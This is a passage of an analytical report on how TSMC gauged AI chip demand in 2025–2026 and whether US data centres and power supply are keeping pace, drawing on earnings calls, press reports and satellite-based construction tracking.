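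Some customers may even build their own fabs. Zhang (2026), in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*, reports that the first phase of Terafab involves investing more than $16.8 billion. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is expected to contribute its knowledge of chip design, manufacturing and packaging. Terafab could give Intel experience and TSMC's customers another manufacturer to use, though a new factory would still take just as many years to prepare.

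Hariharan asked in July whether a long shortage was bad for TSMC for this reason. Wei said that TSMC considers its competitors whenever it plans its business. In October he said more directly that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. In December TSMC committed another $100 billion to US chip plants (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

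## How else has TSMC tested the demand, and what has it decided to build?

TSMC was asking cloud providers about their plans at least a year before it sent staff to their building sites. In October 2025, Wei said on TSMC's earnings call (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) that several teams from different parts of the company estimate demand, both top-down and bottom-up. TSMC has more than 500 customers and starts working with them two to three years ahead, so Wei thought it probably had "the deepest and widest look possible in the industry".

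TSMC does not publish its calculations, but an invented example shows how it can check one estimate against the other. For the top-down estimate, suppose cloud providers can open 10 gigawatts of AI data centres in a year, and each gigawatt has room for 500,000 accelerators, or 5 million in total. If one wafer yields enough chips for 25 accelerators, TSMC needs 200,000 wafers. For the bottom-up estimate, suppose Nvidia plans to sell 4 million accelerators and the designers of custom chips plan another 3 million. TSMC would then need 280,000 wafers. Either the designers are too hopeful or the 10-gigawatt estimate is too low, and visits to building sites can help TSMC decide which.

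Cloud providers were already asking TSMC directly for capacity by October 2025. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked whether this changed TSMC's forecast that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-40s percentage each year until 2029. Wei said growth looked a little better than that, called the numbers "insane", and promised an update early in 2026.

### Wei's talks with the cloud providers

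On the January call, Hariharan asked about fears of an AI bubble. Wei replied that he had spent the previous three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and all the cloud providers to make sure the demand was real. According to TSMC's transcript, he asked them what they used AI for and whether it paid. They showed him evidence that it helped their businesses grow and improved their financial returns. One said AI had helped its social media and software, and its customer numbers kept rising. Wei also checked the cloud providers' finances and found that the companies were "very rich", in better shape than TSMC.

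He also said AI had helped to raise productivity in TSMC's own fabs, and described a gain of 1 or 2 percent as free money for the company.

When Laura Chen asked about electricity, Wei said TSMC had also looked at turbine suppliers, plans for nuclear plants, and the supply of racks and cooling systems. He said everything was "so far, so good".

These questions were a more direct test of whether data centres need the chips than October's visits were, because Wei asked what the chips were for and whether they earned money. But the answers came from companies that wanted more chips, and TSMC published none of the evidence. A cloud provider can also be rich from older businesses, such as advertising or office software, while losing money on AI. Wei said "I do not know" when asked whether the chip industry could have three, four or five good years in a row.

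TSMC nevertheless raised its forecast that day for annual growth in AI accelerator revenue, from the mid-40s percent to the mid-to-high 50s. At the old rate, this revenue would have grown to about 6.4 times its starting level in five years. After these talks, TSMC expected 2029 revenue to be about 50% higher than the old forecast implied.

TSMC's later checks relied less on what buyers told it. In July it was following the progress of buildings and racks, and by October it had sent its own staff to check. In a note of 15 October, quoted in STAR Market Daily's *什么信号？台积电调整产能分配机制* (2026), the brokerage CLSA said TSMC monitors US data centres and their power to help judge whether demand will hold up.

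### What TSMC decided to spend

| Date | Checks TSMC described | What it decided or announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Planning from the top down and bottom up; talks with cloud providers | 2025 capital budget narrowed from $38–42 billion to $40–42 billion |
| January 2026 | Wei's questions about use, finances, power, racks and cooling | 2025 spending came to $40.9 billion; 2026 budget of $52–56 billion |
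| July 2026 | Progress of data-centre buildings, locations, demand and racks | 2026 budget raised to $60–64 billion; Arizona commitment raised from $165 billion to $265 billion |
| October 2026 | Its own teams at US data centres | 2026 budget kept; another 3-nanometre fab in Taiwan; Texas under assessment |
| 4 December 2026 | None | Start of work on the fifth Arizona fab; commitment still $265 billion |

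In October 2025 TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told Hariharan that capital spending at a company of TSMC's size was unlikely to jump in any one year. Nine months later the midpoint of the 2026 budget was $62 billion, 52 percent more than TSMC spent in 2025.

TSMC's revenue has grown nearly as fast. The table below compares the two, using the midpoint of the 2026 budget and TSMC's forecast of 44 percent revenue growth.

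| Year | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Spending as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 36 | 76 | 47% |
| 2023 | 30 | 69 | 44% |
| 2024 | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| 2025 | 41 | 122 | 34% |
| 2026 (planned) | 62 | 176 | 35% |

By this measure TSMC is building less aggressively than it did in 2022, just before its last slump. It can also pay for the fabs itself. In 2025 its operations brought in NT$2.3 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion of that on fabs and equipment. It ended the year with $98 billion in cash and securities.

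But the ratio of spending to revenue could worsen quickly. TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a spending figure for 2027, but 张 reports that analysts polled by Bloomberg expected $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. If TSMC spent $75 billion and its revenue fell by 9 percent, as it did in 2023, spending would return to 47 percent of revenue.

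TSMC has said more about the direction of its spending than about the amount. It spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025, and 박 reports that in October it again said the total for 2026 to 2028 would be considerably higher. If the Bloomberg average is right, TSMC's spending from the start of 2026 will pass $101 billion before the end of 2027.

### The $100 billion that Trump counted twice

The $100 billion that Deutscher reported as a new commitment on 4 December is not new money. TSMC had announced it in July.

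The confusion began at a ceremony near Phoenix, where Wei and President Donald Trump marked the start of work on the fifth fab. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) reports that Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and that Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. A TSMC spokesperson then told Reuters that Wei had already mentioned the sum on the July earnings call, and that the official total was still $265 billion. IT之家's *台积电回应“对美投资追加1000亿美元* (2026) explains that Wei was referring to July's increase from $165 billion to $265 billion, and that Trump counted the same $100 billion twice.

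The White House stood by its figure of $365 billion when Reuters asked. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) quotes a White House release from the next day that repeats it. TSMC's figure is the one to use because the money is TSMC's and the company has to account for it to its investors.

July's $100 billion is for four more plants in Arizona. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* describes them as fabs for 2-nanometre or more advanced processes. They bring the planned total to 12 plants for making and packaging chips, along with a research centre. At least two of the 12 will do packaging, and TSMC also plans to use its A14 process there.

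The $265 billion equals more than four years of TSMC's worldwide spending at the 2026 rate. It covers plants that TSMC will build over many years, and TSMC can slow the later ones if demand falls short, but most of the 2026 budget goes on buildings and machines that TSMC is paying for now.

### Nearly 20 fabs or nearly 25?

Accounts of the October call differ on how much TSMC has under construction. 张 quotes Wei as saying there were nearly 25 projects worldwide, while 大紀元's *台積電全球擴產* (2026) gives the number as nearly 20 fabs. 张 also says TSMC plans 13 plants in Taiwan, for advanced processes and packaging, and five or six abroad over the next few years. The total of 18 or 19 fits the lower number. The higher one may include smaller projects, such as extensions to existing plants.

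Either number is far above TSMC's usual pace, but it doesn't translate directly into chip output, because some of the plants will package chips rather than make wafers and many will not reach full output for years. According to 박, TSMC said its total capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, and that most future growth would be in advanced processes.

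In October, TSMC decided to build an extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, and start volume production there in the first half of 2028. By then the process will be more than five years old, and TSMC plans to be making its newer A14 chips in volume the same year. TSMC would have little reason to build the fab if it expected customers to leave 3-nanometre chips soon or the AI boom to end in 2027.

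TSMC is also moving faster in Arizona, where its second fab is now due to open in 2027. In January, TrendForce, a market-research firm, still gave the opening date as 2028.

TSMC's plans outside Arizona are less certain. By October, the Texas assessment had not led to a decision. *Keine Schwäche in Sicht* (2026), a German investors' news item from late November, describes TSMC as planning a Texas plant worth billions, but that is weaker evidence than a company announcement.

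The talks about Terafab were also unfinished. Wei said TSMC was exploring whether it could use some of the factory's capacity, and that several forms of cooperation were possible. If Musk's companies paid for the building, they would share the cost of any unused capacity, which TSMC normally bears alone. A customer's willingness to share that cost would also be better evidence of its demand than a forecast.

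### Cliff Hou's statement in November

On 23 November Cliff Hou, a TSMC senior vice president, said he had seen no customer change its orders or shipments because of recent events, and no weakening in long-term demand. He was speaking as chairman of the Taiwan Semiconductor Industry Association, according to *台積電侯永清：AI成長趨勢不變* (Central News Agency, 2026). He also said the output of Taiwan's chip industry should reach NT$9.19 trillion in 2026, up more than 40 percent from NT$6.5 trillion in 2025.

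The events probably included Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive of Nvidia, one of TSMC's largest customers, and his return 11 days later.

Hou made the statement after a meeting that Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, called with leaders of industry and finance. DIGITIMES' *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心* (2026) says the meeting was meant to maintain confidence in the economy, at a time of frequent bad news about AI. Hou would have found it awkward to announce a fall in orders there, but denying one would also have been risky, because TSMC's next results would reveal it.

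Even if he was entirely right, steady orders are limited evidence while chips are scarce. A customer with doubts about 2028 has little reason to give up its wafers for 2027, because it may not get them back. If one customer did cut its order, others would be waiting to take the wafers.

### Credit limits and cash in advance

On 16 November, a week before Hou spoke, the Chinese business paper STAR Market Daily reported that TSMC had set up a credit assessment system to check whether customers could afford their orders. It starts with the customer's balance sheet and also considers past losses, how competitive the customer's products are and its prospects. A customer that orders more than its limit must pay the difference in cash, and some must pay in advance to secure capacity.

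STAR Market Daily took this from Taiwan's Commercial Times, which cited unnamed people in the industry. *TSMC Says AI Chip Orders Haven't Budged* (Faisal, 2026) credits a Chinese technology site, Kuai Keji, and dates the first reports to 18–20 November, but STAR Market Daily's article is older. The many later versions, including TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), add little confirmation if they all rely on the same anonymous sources. Faisal writes that TSMC has neither confirmed the reports nor announced a new policy.

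Part of what they describe may be routine. International accounting rules require companies to estimate how much of what customers owe them will go unpaid, using past losses and the outlook for each group of customers. The Commercial Times account uses much the same terms as those rules. TSMC also already takes prepayments. It held NT$234.2 billion of them (roughly $7.4 billion) at the end of June 2026, and Faisal describes these as standard deposits. A firm limit with cash due above it would be new.

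As an example of such a limit, suppose a customer orders $1 billion of chips and has a 5 percent chance of failing to pay, in which case TSMC would lose 60 percent of the money. The expected loss is $30 million. If TSMC is willing to risk only $15 million on this customer, it would supply $500 million of chips on credit and ask for the other $500 million in cash. TSMC could lose a large share of the money on AI chips, because a custom accelerator made for one company is of little use to anyone else.

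The companies most affected would be the smaller firms that help cloud providers design custom chips. STAR Market Daily explains that they must pay TSMC when the wafers are finished, but are paid themselves only after packaging and final delivery. The larger the order, the more cash they need in between. Taiwan's MediaTek, Global Unichip and Alchip have been raising money through convertible bonds, share sales or bank loans.

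Credit limits would make some exaggerated orders too expensive, but a rich cloud provider could still pay cash for twice the chips it has room for, while a small designer with a real customer waiting might have to cut its order. STAR Market Daily also reports that, in principle, TSMC doesn't let customers sublet or auction their capacity. This rule addresses exaggeration more directly, because a company that books too much can't sell the excess.

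Even if the reports are true, TSMC may not have begun to doubt the boom. A supplier that can't meet demand can insist on better terms from everyone, and Chen had noted in October how openly TSMC was using its bargaining power. But a limit based on each customer's balance sheet suggests that TSMC worries about some buyers more than others. The reported terms would also protect only part of what TSMC has at stake, because cash in advance covers the chips a customer has ordered but not the fab TSMC built expecting that customer's orders for the next ten years.

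### Would TSMC have built as much anyway?

US policy gave TSMC strong reasons to expand in Arizona, whatever its staff found at data centres. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan agreed a trade deal that cut tariffs on Taiwanese exports to 15 percent. Electronics360, a trade site for engineers, reports that the Trump administration was also imposing a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips, with an exemption for chips imported to build up the US technology supply chain. Under the deal's published terms, a Taiwanese company building new US chip capacity could import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of chip tariffs during construction.

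That same month TrendForce relayed a Bloomberg report that the deal would commit TSMC to at least four more plants in Arizona, which could cost $100 billion or more. In July TSMC announced four more plants and another $100 billion of investment. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026), Trump had spoken of the money on 1 July, two weeks before the company confirmed it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the new investment as a result of the January deal, in which Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion directly in the United States. The previous increase, from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025, also came in a White House announcement.

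TSMC had commercial reasons to grow in Arizona and might have done so without the government deal. It was close to buying a second site there in October 2025, three months before the deal, and Wei said in January that its American AI customers were asking for chips made in the United States. But if Bloomberg's report was right, TSMC had settled the outline of July's commitment by January, so what it learned from data centres between then and July cannot have been decisive. Bloomberg's source also expected the four plants to open in the 2030s, which would be too late to supply the data centres that TSMC's teams visited.

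American pressure is a poor explanation for what TSMC is building in Taiwan. About 70 percent of the plants in 张's breakdown are there, while Washington wants production moved to the United States. TSMC expects its new overseas fabs to take two to three percentage points off its gross margin in their early years, which at its third-quarter revenue would be $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion a quarter. If it had doubted the demand, it could have satisfied Washington by building in Arizona and cutting its plans at home. Instead, it added the fab in Tainan. It may have done so partly for fear of losing customers to Intel or Samsung, but it would have that fear only if it expected those customers to be buying chips.

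Politics therefore seems to better explain where TSMC builds than how much. The total more likely reflects TSMC's view of demand, which rests mainly on its orders and its talks with buyers. The site visits can't have had much influence on the total yet, because TSMC had set both the $60–64 billion budget and the $265 billion commitment by July and changed neither in October.

Outsiders also can't tell how TSMC would have responded to a bad result, because it called every check it described in 2026 encouraging. The nearest precedent is October 2022, when TSMC cut that year's budget by about a tenth. It made no such cut in October 2026, which suggests it saw no similar weakness. TSMC gave its 2026 budget on its January call. If it follows the same timetable in January 2027, that will be the first annual budget it has set since its teams visited the data centres.

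## How many of the planned US data centres are being built on time?

TSMC called the feedback from US data centres good, but most published counts of construction are less encouraging. About a quarter of the large data centres due to open worldwide in 2025 were late. Of the US capacity due in 2026, only a third to a half was under construction by spring or early summer, depending on the count. Much of the rest was never likely to open in 2026, and some of it may never have gone beyond an announcement.

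### From announcement to operation

Developers announce far more data centres than they build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found plans for 241 gigawatts of capacity, with only 33 percent of it, about 80 gigawatts, under active development, according to CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Ben Hertz-Shargel of Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2026) in March that developers would never build many of the other projects. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* gives a similar share, based on thousands of planned US facilities.

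There is no good national total for data centre capacity with permits, because counties, cities and states each issue their own permits. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, monitors thousands of government and utility websites, some of which still publish scanned or handwritten documents.

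Counts of how much data centre capacity is under construction differ widely. Sightline Climate, a data company, found that about a third of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the US in 2026 was under construction, according to Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies counted 24 gigawatts due that year, with 12 under construction, ServerNews reported in June.

The property company CBRE found 5.99 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction at the end of 2025, down from 6.35 a year earlier, according to Introl's *The $700 Billion Paradox*. CBRE counts data centres built for rent in the main US markets, not the campuses that cloud providers build for themselves, so the fall doesn't show that total construction was shrinking. In October 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that construction starts were still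 rising.

For data centres already running, the best public source is the database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest AI sites. It covers 96 sites with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. Most are in the United States, but some are abroad, including two in Malaysia. Epoch estimates that the database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent.

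| Who counted | What they counted | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie | Disclosed plans | 241 |
| Wood Mackenzie | Plans under active development | about 80 |
| Jefferies, June 2026 | US capacity due in 2026 | 24 |
| Jefferies, June 2026 | The part of it under construction | 12 |
| Sightline, spring 2026 | US capacity due in 2026 | 12 |
| Sightline, spring 2026 | The part of it under construction | 4 to 5 |
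| CBRE, end of 2025 | Under construction for rent in main US markets | 6 |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | Capacity of the AI sites it tracks | 19.6 |

A data centre's capacity in gigawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the computers alone can draw, or facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch's 19.6 gigawatts of facility power correspond to 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Comparing one company's IT power with another's facility power can produce an error of a third or more, even if both figures are correct.

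### Where the "half" came from

Jefferies said builders had started only half of the data centres due in 2026, The Register reported on 17 June. It took developers' announcements at face value, which would give the US 160 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, and compared that total with what was under construction. Up to 80 percent of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 had not been started. Jefferies thought the industry could realistically open 15 to 20 gigawatts a year and called forecasts of 40 gigawatts close to fantasy. It also warned that developers often ask several power companies to connect the same project, which inflates the totals.

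A similar number had been in the news since February, but it meant something different. Latitude Media (2026) reported that Sightline had looked at 140 projects worldwide, with 16 gigawatts due in 2026, and found 5 gigawatts under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that the other 11 gigawatts showed no sign of work, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be late. On 1 April Bloomberg reported Sightline's US figures, and other outlets soon wrote that half of US data centres faced delay or cancellation.

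Knuhtsen and colleagues published their rebuttal the day after The Register's story, but they were responding to Sightline's figures, not Jefferies'. They argue that Sightline missed a lot of construction. In their satellite data, the two largest cloud providers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts of capacity for themselves.

They also object that the total included projects nobody should have expected in 2026. A developer called Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus, Data City, with the first 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images show no work there. Cloudburst promised 50 megawatts in Texas by late 2026 as the first part of a 1.2-gigawatt site. Some public estimates put the whole 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, an error that would add 1.15 gigawatts of "delayed" capacity, almost a tenth of Sightline's US total.

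The first objection looks right. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was due to add about 0.9 gigawatts in 2026, nearly a fifth of all the capacity Sightline found under construction worldwide. One campus is unlikely to have had such a large share.

Jefferies' count is more reliable, since it found more than twice as much US construction. It is also less alarming than it sounds. Jefferies estimated that 8.9 gigawatts became operational in 2025, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*. If all 12 gigawatts under construction in June opened by December, the 2026 total would be about a third higher, even though developers would have missed half of their announced target. Some of the 12 will surely be delayed until 2027.

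Later reports contain less new data than they seem to. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) describes a July estimate by the energy data firm Currence that 30 to 50 percent of 2026 capacity would be late. But Currence gave the same figures as Sightline had in February: 16 gigawatts due, 5 under construction and 11 with no visible progress. A new count would almost certainly have differed after five months of building, so this is probably the same data.

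The figures for 2025 are firmer because the year is over. Sightline found that 26 percent of 110 projects worldwide were late. Currence reports that more than a quarter of expected capacity missed its date, and that another 10 percent of projects quietly moved their dates. Delays may have worsened since then. In June, *America's Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule* (Blunt, 2026) reported that construction had fallen further behind its targets in recent months.

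### How outsiders follow a building site

Satellite images show when builders clear the land, put on the roof and install outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free images are taken often but show little detail, while the best commercial ones show individual fans on cooling units. Researchers can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation.

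The cooling equipment also gives an idea of the site's size, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to that of its computers. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

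Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in a permit implied almost the same capacity. Most estimates are rougher. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 500 megawatts probably has between about 360 and 700. It once wrongly estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook condensers for cooling towers. The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

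| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cleared land, roofs, outdoor equipment | Whether chips are inside and running |
| Cooling equipment | Roughly how much computing the site can support | Hidden cooling; how busy the computers are |
| Building and air permits | Planned size, layout, dates and generators | Later changes; documents that governments don't put online |
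| Utility and pipeline filings | How much power or gas the site needs, and from when | Duplicate requests; progress on the building |
| Company statements | Chip deliveries and handover dates | Delays the company prefers not to mention |
| Visits and drones | Installed equipment; heat from working computers | Sites closed to visitors; changes after the visit |

These kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. Images of OpenAI's New Mexico site from June 2026 show structural work on the main buildings, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes as consistent with completion in 2028. But regulators' files showed that the site had no approved way to get its gas, which was the main problem and could not be seen in the images.

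Drones with thermal cameras come closest to proving that a data centre is running. SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, uses them to confirm that a building is giving off heat. If the owner let TSMC's staff inside, they could also see whether the racks had arrived.

It also matters whether others can check the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

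### Abilene against its schedule

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) said the first two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025 and the other six would be complete in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* is a dated log of what happened.

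| Buildings | Crusoe's date | When Epoch thinks they were operating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power in first half of 2025 | Late September 2025 |
| 2 | Power in first half of 2025 | Late December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | Mid-2026 | Late May 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | Early November 2026, unconfirmed |

Whether Crusoe was late depends on what counts as finished. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, so the first building may well have had power on time. Epoch allowed another three months to install that building's roughly 50,000 accelerators. By late July 2026 the last four buildings all had their structure and roof. A builder might reasonably have called them nearly complete, but Epoch could not confirm that any of them was running.

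The third and fourth buildings show how easily an outside observer can misjudge progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (17 April 2026) estimated that four buildings were operating. The third and fourth had looked complete in a March satellite image, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch moved its estimated date for the third and fourth buildings from 1 April to late May, and for the last two from July to November.

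Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings. A Crusoe press release indicated that they were still not online in June, so even late May may have been too early. Two such buildings hold about 100,000 accelerators, which had to be installed later or elsewhere.

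Epoch got firmer evidence on 10 September, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Oracle gave no date for the last two. For those, Epoch relied on a comparison with an earlier building. In March the eighth building looked about as far along as the third had the previous September, and the third took about seven more months.

If Epoch is right about November, the whole campus opened about four months late. Building 1.2 gigawatts from bare ground in under two and a half years is still fast.

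### Workers, chillers and permits

Grid connections and power equipment cause many of the delays, but a site with plenty of electricity can still be late, partly because skilled workers are scarce. About 2,000 people a day were working at Abilene in March 2025, and Crusoe expected that to rise to nearly 5,000. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies there pay inflated wages and provide housing, and that at their next sites they increasingly use prefabricated parts, which need fewer skilled workers. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that shortages of skilled labour and materials had delayed some of Oracle's data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, although total planned capacity had not changed.

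Installing equipment can take longer than putting up the building around it. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to finish a 50-megawatt building for the cloud company Nebius in four months, and 100 megawatts by the end of 2025. Late deliveries from suppliers delayed the project by two months. DataOne put up the walls quickly but took much longer to fit the electrical and cooling equipment. In September an executive said the full building was almost ready, but satellite images showed enough chillers, which cool water or air, for only half of it. By mid-December about 25 megawatts were running. The building took ten or eleven months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast.

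New chips can cause delays too. Core Scientific, which was preparing sites in Texas and elsewhere for CoreWeave, blamed part of its delay on design changes for Nvidia's GB200 servers. It also had trouble with permits and bad weather. Another cause, according to Jefferies, is that developers were signing up fewer users than they had expected.

The New Mexico site, known as Project Jupiter, has had the worst trouble with permits. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned to run it on gas turbines in two separate power plants. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and needs a much more demanding permit. The requested limits were 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and did not accept that the limits could be enforced. They received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a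 hearing.

In April 2026 Oracle replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit only about 37 tons but needed gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the federal energy regulator later demanded a full review of other routes. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pipeline slipped to February 2027 after the state refused its route twice. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays, invoking a contract clause about events outside a company's control.

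Oracle told investors in June to expect the first delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

### Local opposition

*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, June 2026) reported that data-centre construction had suffered more setbacks in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Residents commonly object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

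Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that month that this opposition would barely affect 2026. At least 12 states had bills to freeze new approvals, but the places that had adopted a freeze had no advanced projects. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban, and developers planned less than 5 megawatts there. Opponents often stop projects that are still only planned, but seldom ones that already have money, equipment and a half-finished building. A large company that loses a site usually moves the project to other land it owns.

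The opposition has since reached much more important data-centre locations. Texas, which has 14 of the AI sites Epoch covers, more than any other state, introduced a moratorium on data-centre approvals. In *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*, Industrial Info Resources expected the moratorium to have little effect, with nearly $90 billion of projects already under construction there. In September, Loudoun County in Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, paused new applications. According to DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026), the Democrat Gina Hinojosa's victory in the Texas governor's race made policy there harder to predict.

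On 3 November voters decided against data centres in almost every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). The results are a poor guide to national opinion, because places with organised opponents are more likely to hold such votes. But they leave companies looking for land with fewer places to choose from.

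A freeze on new applications has little effect on data centres opening in 2027, because most of them need to have their permits already, but it can have a much larger effect on those planned for 2029 or 2030. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data centre can take more than four years from buying the land to opening. TSMC's newest fabs will reach full output at about that time, so the votes of November 2026 may matter more for those fabs than for the chips TSMC was making that autumn.

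### Are the largest cloud providers on time?

The best evidence that large companies are keeping to schedule is that SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity to be built in North America by the end of 2026 barely changed over six months. The estimate changed by only about 1 percent for data centres that cloud providers build for themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that other companies build and rent out.

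But a forecast can stay the same while the sites are late. If SemiAnalysis had assumed from the start that a building promised for June would open in November, it would have no reason to change its estimate when that happened. A site that slips from August to December also makes no difference to a year-end total. And if one site falls behind while another gets ahead, the two can cancel out in the total. SemiAnalysis also sells these forecasts and cites the revisions as evidence of their accuracy.

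Projects for well-known customers can also be late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* cites a Financial Times report, based on SynMax's satellite data, that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI were likely to be more than three months late. The companies denied this. Epoch also found that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

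| Site | Builder and main customer | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe for Oracle and OpenAI | All eight buildings by mid-2026 | Six delivered by September 2026 |
| New Jersey | DataOne for Nebius | 100 MW by end of 2025 | About 25 MW in mid-December |
| New Mexico | STACK for Oracle and OpenAI | First delivery in first half of 2027 | No finished roofs in June 2026; gas pipeline delayed |
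| Data City | Energy Abundance; no known customer | 300 MW in 2026 | No visible work by June 2026 |

Amazon began building its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic at about the same time as Crusoe started at Abilene. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the Indiana site passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth of that. This shows that Amazon builds quickly, but not whether it met its own schedule.

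The data therefore support a split, but size and wealth don't explain all of it. Projects with no customer often never start. Newer developers do finish projects for rich customers, but often several months late. Cloud providers' own sites seem to do best, though most of the evidence for this comes from one company's private model.

TSMC's good feedback is consistent with all of this. If its teams visited sites such as New Carlisle, they would have found little to worry about. Even at Abilene in October, they would have seen six working buildings and two nearly finished ones, and might reasonably have called Oracle well prepared.

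A delay of a few months also matters less to TSMC than to the owner of the building. A cloud provider with many sites can send its accelerators to another hall that is ready, and while chips are scarce another buyer will usually want them. It would be a bigger problem for TSMC if many large sites were late at once. Sightline's figures may be an early sign of this, since only 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts due in 2027 were under construction in the spring of 2026. But a data centre due in December 2027 that takes 12 to 18 months to build did not need to start until the second half of 2026, so a spring count could not show whether it would be late.

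## Is there enough electricity to run the chips on order?

There is probably enough electricity for most of the chips due in 2026 and 2027, though not always where their owners want to run them. The United States has enough electricity overall, but new data centres are waiting for power lines, substations and, in some regions, power plants, all of which can take longer to build than the data centres themselves. A rough calculation suggests that new accelerators will need about as much power as the data centre capacity due to open can provide, but the margin of error is wide enough that there could be a serious shortage or a comfortable surplus.

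### From a request to a live connection

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, stating the data centre's site, the most power it will draw and how quickly it will start using that power. The utility usually charges a fee to study the request. In Texas the fee is at least $100,000, according to the Idaho National Laboratory's review of state rules (INL, 2025). This is tiny compared with the cost of a large data centre, so it does little to discourage speculative requests.

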